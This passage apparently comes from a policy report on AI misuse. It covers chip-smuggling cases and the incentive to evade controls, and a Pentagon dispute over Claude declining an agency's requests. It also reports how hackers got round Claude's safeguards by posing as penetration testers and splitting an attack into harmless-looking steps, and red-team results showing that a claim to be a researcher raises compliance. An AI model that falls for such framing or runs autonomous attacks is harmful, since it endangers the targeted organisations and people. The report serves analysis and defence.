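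Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject nonproliferation as a main strategy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so controls would need an implausible degree of international cooperation. They also think such controls make society brittle, because one leak can undo safety that depends on a few companies keeping a secret. They would focus instead on resilience, for example by making software more secure and improving defences where attacks do damage.

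The evidence on costs and on the lag of open-weight models supports much of this. But controls are still useful alongside resilience, because they can give defenders time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor are also more persuasive about cyberattacks than about biological weapons, because defences against biological weapons take much longer to build.

Helen Toner takes a position between the two sides in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees that nobody can keep a given ability scarce for long, because building it gets cheaper every year. But a new ability usually appears first in a few expensive models and takes time to reach everyone else. She calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" and argues that society should use it to prepare. AISI similarly describes the lag of open-weight models in hacking as time for defenders to prepare.

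If Toner is right, the buffer has to last as long as it takes to put a defence in place. A buffer of four or even nine months doesn't help a hospital that replaces its computers every ten years. Limits on chips and better protection of weights could lengthen the buffer, but a single developer could end it for everyone by publishing a leading model early.

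## Why people, companies and states evade controls

Controls on chips, weights and accounts give defenders time only while most people obey them. Those who break the controls usually have familiar motives, such as money or fear of a rival, and a simple calculation explains much of what they do.

### When evasion pays

Suppose someone gains G by evading a control unnoticed but loses L if the authorities find out. If p is the chance of getting caught, the expected result of evading is:

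(1 − p) × G − p × L

Evading a control has a positive expected payoff when p, the chance of getting caught, is below G/(G + L), where G is the gain from evading it without getting caught and L is the loss from getting caught. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, the threshold is 10/40, or 25%, so someone who puts the chance of getting caught at 20% will evade the control, but someone who puts it at 30% will not.

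A government can reduce evasion by making detection more likely or by lowering the threshold. Either doubling the loss to 60 or halving the gain to 5 lowers the threshold to about 14%. People act on the chance of detection they believe they face, so a well-publicised arrest can deter others even if inspectors have become no better at catching evaders.

The model fits states poorly. A government that wants forbidden chips or a stolen AI model can use agents abroad and shelter them afterwards, so nobody involved has to go to prison. It may lose trade or goodwill, but it may value a military advantage enough to accept any likely penalty. States also write their own laws, so an intelligence service that runs an AI model without safeguards at home may not be evading any controls.

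### What criminals stand to lose

A fraudster who misuses a hosted model is much more likely to lose an account than to go to prison. Suppose, using invented figures, that an account earns him $500 if the developer doesn't notice and costs $20 to replace. To make the fraud unprofitable, the developer would have to catch about 96% of such accounts (500/520) before they earned anything. If stricter identity checks raised the cost of a new account to $500, that threshold would fall to 50%.

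Criminals also want to avoid being monitored. The police can obtain a developer's records, so some criminals will accept a weaker, altered open-weight model that runs on their own computer. Downloading one may be legal, in which case only the punishment for the eventual crime can deter them.

### What companies stand to gain

Companies can save on training by distilling a competitor's model. The risk is small where nobody enforces the competitor's terms. Fox News reports that services reselling access to American models operate openly in China.

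Other companies want to sell to customers the law bars them from supplying. Chinese developers will pay well for advanced chips, but American export rules prohibit many of these sales. Nvidia and AMD have lobbied legally against the rules, while some smaller sellers have turned to smuggling.

A developer may also weaken its own safeguards because strict ones drive customers away. For example, if refusals cost a developer $30 million a year in lost business, and an incident caused by weaker safeguards would cost it $500 million, weakening them saves it money as long as the yearly chance of such an incident is below 6%. This calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else, so the developer can profit from a decision that is bad for the public.

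### Three smuggling cases

The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Court cases from 2025 and 2026 show how people have evaded this requirement.

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and others falsified the shipping papers, and wire transfers from China provided more than $50 million to fund the scheme. Prosecutors allege that in a connected scheme, workers at American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, "SANDKYAN", before the chips left the country.

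KEDT (2025) reported that the prosecutor described Hao Global as a shell company with virtually no assets. The company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain. For a company that can pay, the maximum fine, a loss of 2G, puts the threshold at one in three. A company with nothing can't pay, so the only real deterrent was the prison sentence of up to ten years that Hsu faced.

The buyers in China risked only their money. A buyer that pays $100 for chips worth $300 to it gains $200 if they arrive and loses $100 if they don't, so it should keep ordering unless more than two-thirds of its shipments fail. American officials seized over $50 million in chips and cash during the whole investigation, only about a third of $160 million.

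In a much larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that the three had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claim to be their final user. A shipping firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

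The manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, so the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. They later used some of them for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras filmed the broker and an associate preparing for that inspection by using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers.

The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three.

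If the allegations are true, the people who arranged the sales deceived colleagues whose job was to prevent such sales. A salesperson can profit from an illegal deal while the employer suffers most of the damage to its reputation, so some employees may evade controls even when their company has good reason to comply.

The main charge carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, regardless of the value of the goods. Someone who already risks a long sentence may see little reason to keep the scheme small. If the loss stays at 30 while the gain rises from 10 to 100, the threshold rises from 25% to 77%. Prosecutors allege that the scheme became more brazen over time.

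The third case began with an arrest on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, with the Chinese government among the buyers. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order in the indictment, about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100 chips. The packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, but soon afterwards one of Lui's associates allegedly emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China. In 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia.

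That order gives a rough price. If each server held eight chips, which is usual, Earthmade paid about $35,000 per chip.

| Case | Value of the goods | Rough number of chips at $35,000 each | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | 4,500 | Company and owner pleaded guilty |
| Servers ordered through Southeast Asia | About $2.5 billion ordered, at least $510 million of it allegedly diverted within weeks in spring 2025 | 14,500 for the $510 million | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |
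| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million, allegedly | 8,500 | Owner arrested and charged |

Newer chips cost more, so the true numbers may be lower. But even 14,500 chips, running at the speed assumed earlier for training, could repeat the estimated training of Kimi K2.5 in about 12 days.

### The odds of getting caught

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau has to find such schemes among a huge volume of legal trade. Dennis (2026) points out in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* that it does this with a fraction of the money that moves along the smuggling route. The replica servers also suggest that an inspection is weak evidence if the inspector checks only boxes and labels.

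Nvidia calls smuggling "a losing proposition", according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The company does not support or repair restricted products, and a spokesman quoted in Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* said that the complexity of data centres makes smuggling very difficult. Without repairs, a chip is worth less to its buyer, which lowers G. But buyers evidently still want restricted chips. In September 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over exports to China of the B300, a more recent Nvidia chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

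American policy has also been inconsistent. CyberScoop noted that in late 2025 prosecutors were pursuing people for diverting the same technologies that President Trump was allowing to be sold to China. Legal sales reduce the premium a smuggler can charge, so they probably reduce smuggling, but they also give buyers what the controls were meant to deny them.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model without smuggled chips by renting chips in another country. It sends its data over the internet and downloads the trained weights, so no chip has to enter China. This may be legal, depending on the rules in force.

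Ownership can be as hard to follow as location. In November 2026, a CBS News investigation found that some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A sale inside the United States is not an export, so the first buyer needs no export licence.

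The Commerce Department has since said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries will need licences, with an exception based on US headquarters, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). If the exception covers American companies with Chinese owners, the route that CBS News described remains open.

### How many chips get through

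Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that reach China despite the rules. The three cases add up to about $970 million if only $510 million of the Southeast Asian company's servers went to China, and to almost $3 billion if all of them did. At $35,000 per chip, that is between 28,000 and 84,000 chips. This estimate depends partly on allegations that no court has tested.

Those figures cover only the schemes that investigators found. The total would be $2 billion to $6 billion if they found half of all smuggling by value, and $10 billion to $30 billion if they found a tenth. There is no good way to tell which is closer, because successful smugglers leave no court records. These totals also exclude rented chips.

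The companies that comment on the problem also have interests in it. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei called the smuggling "rampant" and urged a crackdown. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that would lose chips. Nvidia, which plays the problem down, would lose sales if the rules became stricter.

### The race between states

States want AI for their armed forces and intelligence services, and each fears that its rivals won't hold back. In his July post, Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and its security ministry. Officials in Beijing could easily imagine the United States doing the same.

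Game theorists represent this kind of problem with a table of payoffs. Suppose states A and B must each either hold back from building dangerous military AI or race to build it. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and at first only their order matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
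| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Mutual restraint can become stable if each side can catch the other cheating. Suppose A races in secret, and B has a chance *d* of noticing in time to race as well. A's expected payoff is then 4 × (1 − *d*) + 1 × *d*, or 4 − 3*d*. This is less than the 3 A would get from mutual restraint when *d* is above one in three. The evasion threshold is also one in three, because A would gain 1 by cheating unnoticed and lose 2 if B found out.

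B would have to find out early enough, which is hard when nobody outside a data centre can see what its chips are computing. Detailed inspections might reveal secrets the inspected state wants to protect. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official who now works for OpenAI, has urged American negotiators to consider what information China would give in return for American information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

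Restraint is also easier if winning the race is less attractive. A state that raced alone might build a system it could not control, or terrorists might steal its model. If this fear reduces the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, holding back becomes the better choice for a state that expects its rival to do the same. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 3*q*, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* is above one half. Both sides racing is still a stable outcome, because neither wants to be the only one to stop. With these payoffs, the two states most need confidence that the other will hold back, so a credible public commitment could make a real difference.

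Real governments don't know these payoffs and may disagree about them. An official who thinks uncontrolled AI is science fiction will think the first version of the table is right, and a colleague who worries about it may think the second is. There are also more than two states, and private companies build much of the AI.

Those companies are in a similar race. The Business Times reported that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" in such a close race. A government that could halt every domestic developer at once would remove the fear of being the only one to stop, at least among companies in that country.

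### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also use lawful means, such as contracts and purchasing rules, to press developers to loosen their safeguards. The clearest recent example is from the United States.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to remove its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The armed forces already used Claude in classified systems, and reportedly used it in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

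On 3 March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. This allowed the Pentagon to bar other companies from using Anthropic's products in their work for it, so Anthropic stood to lose much more than its own military contracts. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington.

The Pentagon's main argument was about reliability. It told the court that Claude had declined to help one agency's researchers with their questions, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the department feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Commanders have good reason to worry about equipment that may refuse an order, and many people would prefer elected governments to decide how armies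 fight.

Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety and had not given it a fair chance to respond. It also argued that the law required evidence of malice, which Hegseth had not claimed. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that Anthropic had resolved the refusals and that the government kept using its version of Claude after calling the company a risk. This continued use is hard to explain if Claude was an urgent danger.

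The two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that a customer can reject a vendor's terms, but the government may not use other powers to punish the vendor for those terms.

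On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. The judges also disagreed about motive. The majority in Washington found that Hegseth had acted because contract talks failed, not because of anything Anthropic had said in public.

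According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority in the Washington ruling accepted that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. All refusal training constrains a model in this way, so other developers that want military customers now have a reason to do less of it, or to sell the armed forces a separate version that refuses less.

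Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation remained in force in the meantime.

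The Pentagon seems to accept some limits. OpenAI says its military contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These resemble the limits Anthropic defended. Much may depend on who decides whether an operation breaks them, and OpenAI's summary of its contracts doesn't settle that.

### Reasons to comply

Most companies have much more to lose than Hao Global did. If a company could make $10 million from an illegal sale but would lose a lawful business worth $1 billion if caught, the sale is profitable on average only when the chance of being caught is below about 1%. Few penalties are that severe, but the calculation helps explain why smugglers use shell companies and why established firms employ compliance staff.

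Liability for weak safeguards can work the same way. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over how it tests its models, according to Broadband Breakfast. OpenAI called the suit unfair. Lawsuits of this kind make developers pay for some of the harm they would otherwise leave out of their decisions. But they can't reach a developer in a country whose courts ignore such suits, or an anonymous person who posts an altered model.

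Concern for reputation and access to markets can lead a developer either to keep its safeguards or to drop them. Anthropic estimates that the Pentagon's designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Yet in November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, so refusing a powerful customer had not driven investors away. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might have given in.

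States also have reasons to restrain the spread of AI. A government that wants powerful models for its army does not want terrorists to have them, and it can't be sure that terrorists with its models would attack only its enemies. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China on preventing AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. A disease that spread easily would cross borders.

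This shared interest supports some controls much better than others. Two rival governments could both gain from testing models for biological risks before anyone publishes the weights, and neither would have to give up a weapon it was counting on. They have much less reason to accept limits on their own military and intelligence systems.

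## What criminals and states have done with AI so far

Rival governments have little reason to limit their own intelligence services' use of AI, and some of the best-documented misuse is espionage. Criminals and terrorist groups have also used AI. To judge how much missing safeguards contributed to a case, readers need to know who acted, which model they used, what the AI added and how good the evidence is. It also matters whether the user bypassed the safeguards, someone removed them, or the developer never added any that worked against such requests.

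### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software. It concluded that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude to break into companies and government agencies, and it believed the group was working for the Chinese state. According to AP's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China* (2025), the hackers attacked about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks* puts the successes at no more than four.

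The hackers bypassed Claude's safeguards without altering the model. They claimed to work for a legitimate security firm that was testing its clients' defences. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reports that they also broke the work into small steps that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing attack code and sorting the stolen data. People stepped in at a few points to approve the next move or question a result.

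If that estimate measures working time, people still did 10% to 20% of the work, so the same team could run five to ten times as many attacks. But Claude sometimes made things up, including passwords. If checking for such errors took another 10% of the time an attack takes without AI, the team could run only 3.3 to five times as many.

Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that no independent agency had confirmed the link to China, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the claim "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's openness, but asked how the company had identified the hackers and which organisations they had attacked. Anthropic says it identified the hackers from the digital infrastructure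 they used and other clues. It has not named the victims, so outsiders can't ask them what happened.

These doubts apply more to who the hackers worked for, which Anthropic had to infer, than to how they used Claude. Anthropic could read what they asked the model to do, so its account of how they used it is fairly strong evidence.

Other state-backed hackers had already used AI for separate tasks. Mint reports that in the summer of 2025 the security firm Volexity found Chinese-backed hackers using AI to choose targets, write deceptive emails and produce malware. Google reported that hackers linked to the Russian government had attacked Ukraine with malware that, while running, got its instructions from an AI model. GTG-1002 went further by having one model carry out most of an attack.

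### Artex and the breaches at American agencies

On 4 December 2026, the New York Times reported that American officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to break into several government agencies. Reuters summarised the report in The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. LB.ua's *ФБР попередило що хакери використовують штучний інтелект для автоматизації атак у США* (2026) lists the systems involved as an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information, the FBI database that police use to share warrants and check people's backgrounds, and systems at the Department of Agriculture.

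No American agency has officially confirmed a Chinese role, and the Chinese embassy denied one. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that the extent of the breaches was unclear and that specialists found it unusual for so many to happen at once. President Trump played the matter down, saying the two countries spy on each other.

The use of Artex is weak evidence of who the hackers were, because anyone could download it. A Chinese engineer published it in July 2026 for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Microsoft has seen at least four Chinese and two North Korean groups use Artex, as well as hackers seeking money, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add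 ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

Artex has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects it to an outside one, which can be a closed model such as Claude or GPT or an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's. The FBI examined copies of Artex that attackers controlled and found that most used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* quotes the FBI as explaining that the models are capable and fairly cheap, and that it saw no sign of safeguards when attackers described the work as penetration testing.

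GTG-1002 had told Claude much the same story, but the hackers also had to disguise the individual steps, and Anthropic eventually closed their accounts. If the FBI is right, someone who uses Artex with a DeepSeek model does not need to remove any refusals, because the model treats the attack as ordinary security work.

The reports on the American agencies name Artex but not the model behind it. DeepSeek is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess, given the FBI's findings about other attackers. Confirming it would still not show where the model ran. DeepSeek offers a hosted service and also publishes its weights, so the hackers could have used the company's servers, a reseller's or their own.

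### Old techniques at greater speed

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has responded to numerous incidents involving Artex and similar tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA says in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that the tools let attackers work faster, go after more organisations and try more ways in, but don't change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target.

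Microsoft's records show how quickly these attacks can move. Storm-0940, a group Microsoft links to the Chinese state, went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Such access lets an intruder control much of a system. In another case, an AI agent went from searching public code for exposed passwords to taking data in five minutes. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that, according to CrowdStrike, a Chinese group used Artex to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, or almost 13 a day.

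Attackers have also moved this quickly without Artex. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes an attack in July 2026 in which AI agents mapped 21 connected Taiwanese government systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. Tenable sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming its readers, but Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack.

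The speed also makes these attacks easy to notice. In one campaign, Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 failed sign-in attempts, at up to 2,900 a minute. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that such tools "trade stealth for speed", though it warns that future versions may be stealthier. Even if an attack sets off an alarm, an organisation whose security staff go home at night may lose its data before they return.

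Some reports overstate the damage. The FBI's notice, reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says that a breach at the software supplier ConnectWise led to "attempted sign-ins" at more than 2,250 customer organisations. Infosecurity Magazine and The Vanguard USA wrote that the attackers had gained access to those organisations. Sign-in attempts can fail, so the number of victims could be far smaller.

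Artex has spread in the same way as uncensored models. Its developer took the original offline in October 2026 after reports of abuse, saying he had meant it only for authorised testing, but other people already had copies. Researchers soon counted more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. In early November, more than 1,600 Artex control panels were visible on the internet. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, has claimed ownership of Artex and sells a commercial version. Microsoft does not connect the company to the attacks.

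### What armed forces want from open weights

Open-weight models suit armies because developers cannot monitor how they are used or withdraw them. But there is less public evidence that armed forces have adopted such models than there is on espionage. Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes despite the licence, and Chinese research on distilled models describes military and cyber uses. Research papers are good evidence of interest, but they reveal little about how widely soldiers use the models or how well the models perform in the field.

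Better-documented military cases often involve closed models. The American armed forces used Claude in classified systems. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of northern Yemen, used Claude Code in place of a human software engineer to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic hosts Claude Code, so it had at least a chance of noticing this use. That alone may explain why closed models appear more often in the public record.

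### Fraud and theft

Criminals have used Artex much as spies have. The FBI cites attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which hackers seeking money stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. The bureau says Artex lets people with little expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, similarly reported that criminals with few resources had carried out attacks that were previously mostly theoretical for them.

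Amazon watched some of these criminals through decoy systems that it sets up to attract attackers. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, the decoys recorded Artex agents stealing customers' access keys for hosted AI models. The thieves used the stolen keys to run more AI at the customers' expense, and used that AI to find more keys.

If a developer closes an account because its key was stolen, the real customer loses access too. Another campaign in Amazon's records targeted cryptocurrency exchanges, using live deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of a person's face or voice) to get past identity checks. Attackers could use the same trick on an AI developer that checks new customers by video.

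In most of the criminal cases that developers have described, the criminals used ordinary hosted models. These cases include the hacking accounts that Anthropic banned and the network of fake dating profiles. In the Artex cases, another large group, most attackers used Chinese models that nobody is known to have altered. There is much less evidence on how criminals use uncensored models.

Nobody can turn these cases into a reliable percentage. Anthropic can count the accounts it bans, and Microsoft can count the attacks its products detect, but these numbers overlap and measure different things. The cases do show that criminals didn't need an uncensored model for much of what they wanted.

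### How Boko Haram used AI

Boko Haram is a jihadist group in northeast Nigeria. In 2025 and early 2026, a researcher interviewed 27 former members, who said that the group had used AI since 2023, according to Homeland Security News Wire. They said they had used leading commercial systems to learn how to operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and avoid detection. A former commander explained that AI appealed to them because "trial and error can kill you." The former members also said that AI had been important in helping them learn to arm drones.

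The former members may have exaggerated or misremembered, and they can't know how the same attacks would have gone without AI. Still, accounts from 27 people who took part are better evidence than speculation about what terrorists might do. Many of their requests could have come from someone harmless. For example, people ride motorcycles over ditches for sport, but Boko Haram wanted to cross defensive trenches.

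Sceptics argue that the threat is mostly hypothetical. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* points out that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that worst-case scenarios shape much of the discussion. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses.

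The Boko Haram interviews fit this description fairly well, since the group used AI to get better at things it already did. But a chatbot is cheap and easy to adapt, so the preference for simple tools is a reason to expect terrorists to use AI. Many small improvements can also still kill people. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies to keep terrorists off their services, has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help. They involved at least 11 different tools and more than 70 deaths. AI may have caused far fewer of those deaths, since some of the attacks would probably have happened without it.

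### Tests of what models tell a would-be terrorist

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two of the open-weight models were versions that someone had modified to remove their refusals. The testers had listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tried 26 of them. They graded nearly 2,500 responses, or about 90 per model.

The testers asked each question once and never followed up or tried a jailbreak. They worded each request in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and with the claim that the user was a researcher. To measure uplift, they ran equivalent web searches and graded how far a model's answer went beyond what a competent person would have found.

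| What the testers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Responses that refused completely | 57% |
| Responses that warned of the danger and then gave the content anyway | 15% |
| Responses that gave meaningful help beyond an ordinary search | About a third |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Requests about explosives that models refused | About 80% |
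| Requests about planning and avoiding detection that models answered | About two-thirds |
| Compliance by the two models without refusals | 89% and 100% |

Simply claiming to be a researcher made a model about two and a half times as likely to help, while removing its refusals made it comply with nearly every request. An uncensored model therefore matters most for subjects such as explosives, where ordinary models usually refuse. It matters less for planning and avoiding detection, which make up much of what former Boko Haram members described.

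Publishing a model's weights did not by itself make it less safe in these tests. Claude, a closed model that only Anthropic can alter, did best along with Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. China's MiniMax came close behind. But anyone can alter Falcon3, because its weights are public.

The testers call their results a lower bound because a real user would probably try again after a refusal. That seems right for how willing the models are to answer, but it is less clear that the results understate the actual danger, since specialists wrote the questions and a novice might ask worse ones. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer on explosives or on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond public sources. One such answer in about 90 may be enough for the person who gets it, but it doesn't show that a model helps reliably.

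On 18 November, the US Government Accountability Office reported a similar test, in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings in American cities and strikes on the electricity grid. Investigators judged the plans viable, but only on paper. All four are hosted models with their safeguards in place. Claude failed this test despite being among the safest models in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, so a good average score does not rule out serious failures.

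### Novices in a laboratory

No major AI-assisted biological attack is on record, so the most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

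Each group had about 77 people, so those percentages represent four people with AI and five without it. The trial was too small to detect even a large effect on complete success. If ten people with AI had succeeded, chance could still easily have explained the gap.

Hong and colleagues also analyzed the tasks separately, which uses more of the data. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty was wide and included no benefit. If a project required three tasks in a row, and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely (1.4³). That would raise a 6.6% completion rate to about 18%. The trial found no such rise, but it had too few successes to rule one out.

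The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It can't show what later models do, because models have improved a great deal since then and people have had more practice using them. A better model may help a lot if novices fail because they can't work out what went wrong, but may not help much if they fail mainly because they lack manual skill. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from CNAS, an American research institute, that AI's ability to troubleshoot failed experiments could speed up attempts by non-state groups to get biological agents.

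The trial also provides no evidence about trained people. The scientists whom Anthropic found using Claude for worrying research in 2026 were not novices, and a state programme would not depend on novices.

### Whether missing safeguards caused the harm

The following table puts the same questions to each of the main cases.

| Case | Who acted | Model | Safeguards | What AI contributed | Evidence |
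|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Hackers whom Anthropic links to the Chinese state | Claude, hosted | Bypassed | Most steps of the attacks | Anthropic's own records; attribution unconfirmed |
| US agencies, 2026 | Suspected China-linked hackers | Not public, used through Artex | Unknown | Speed and number of attacks | Officials speaking to the press |
| South Korean finance, 2026 | Hackers seeking money | Not public, used through Artex | Unknown | Automation | FBI notice |
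| Theft of AI access keys, 2026 | Several groups with probable links to China | Hosted models, paid for with stolen keys | Account checks bypassed | Searching for more keys | Amazon's decoy systems |
| Boko Haram, since 2023 | Members of the group | Leading commercial models | Bypassed or not triggered | Advice on weapons and tactics | Interviews with 27 former members |
| Houthi rocket software | Houthi forces | Claude, hosted | Bypassed or not triggered | Writing software | Press account |

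No attacker in these cases is known to have used a model whose refusals had been removed. The attackers either deceived the model or used one that had little resistance to begin with. So far, the danger of removing safeguards is better documented than any harm it has caused.

Some of that is because investigators rarely learn about AI use on private machines. Suppose that 1,000 offenders use hosted models and another 1,000 use uncensored models on private machines, and that investigators discover 20% of the first group and 1% of the second. They would know of 200 hosted cases and 10 private ones, so hosted models would make up 95% of known cases but only half of all cases. These figures are invented, but if investigators detect hosted use much more often than private use, the record will overstate the share of offenders who use hosted models.

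Exceptions occur when police seize computers, members leave a group and talk, or attackers leave their own servers open. The FBI learned which models Artex users preferred by examining systems that attackers controlled. Such finds are too rare and haphazard to serve as a sample.

Finding an uncensored model on an offender's computer would not prove that it caused the crime, because the offender might have got the same help from a hosted model by claiming to be a researcher. Removing a model's safeguards makes the clearest difference when ordinary models consistently refuse, the answer is hard to find elsewhere, and the offender couldn't have managed without it. Help with a biological weapon could meet all three conditions, but help with a fraudulent email rarely would.

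### Predictions about the first major attack

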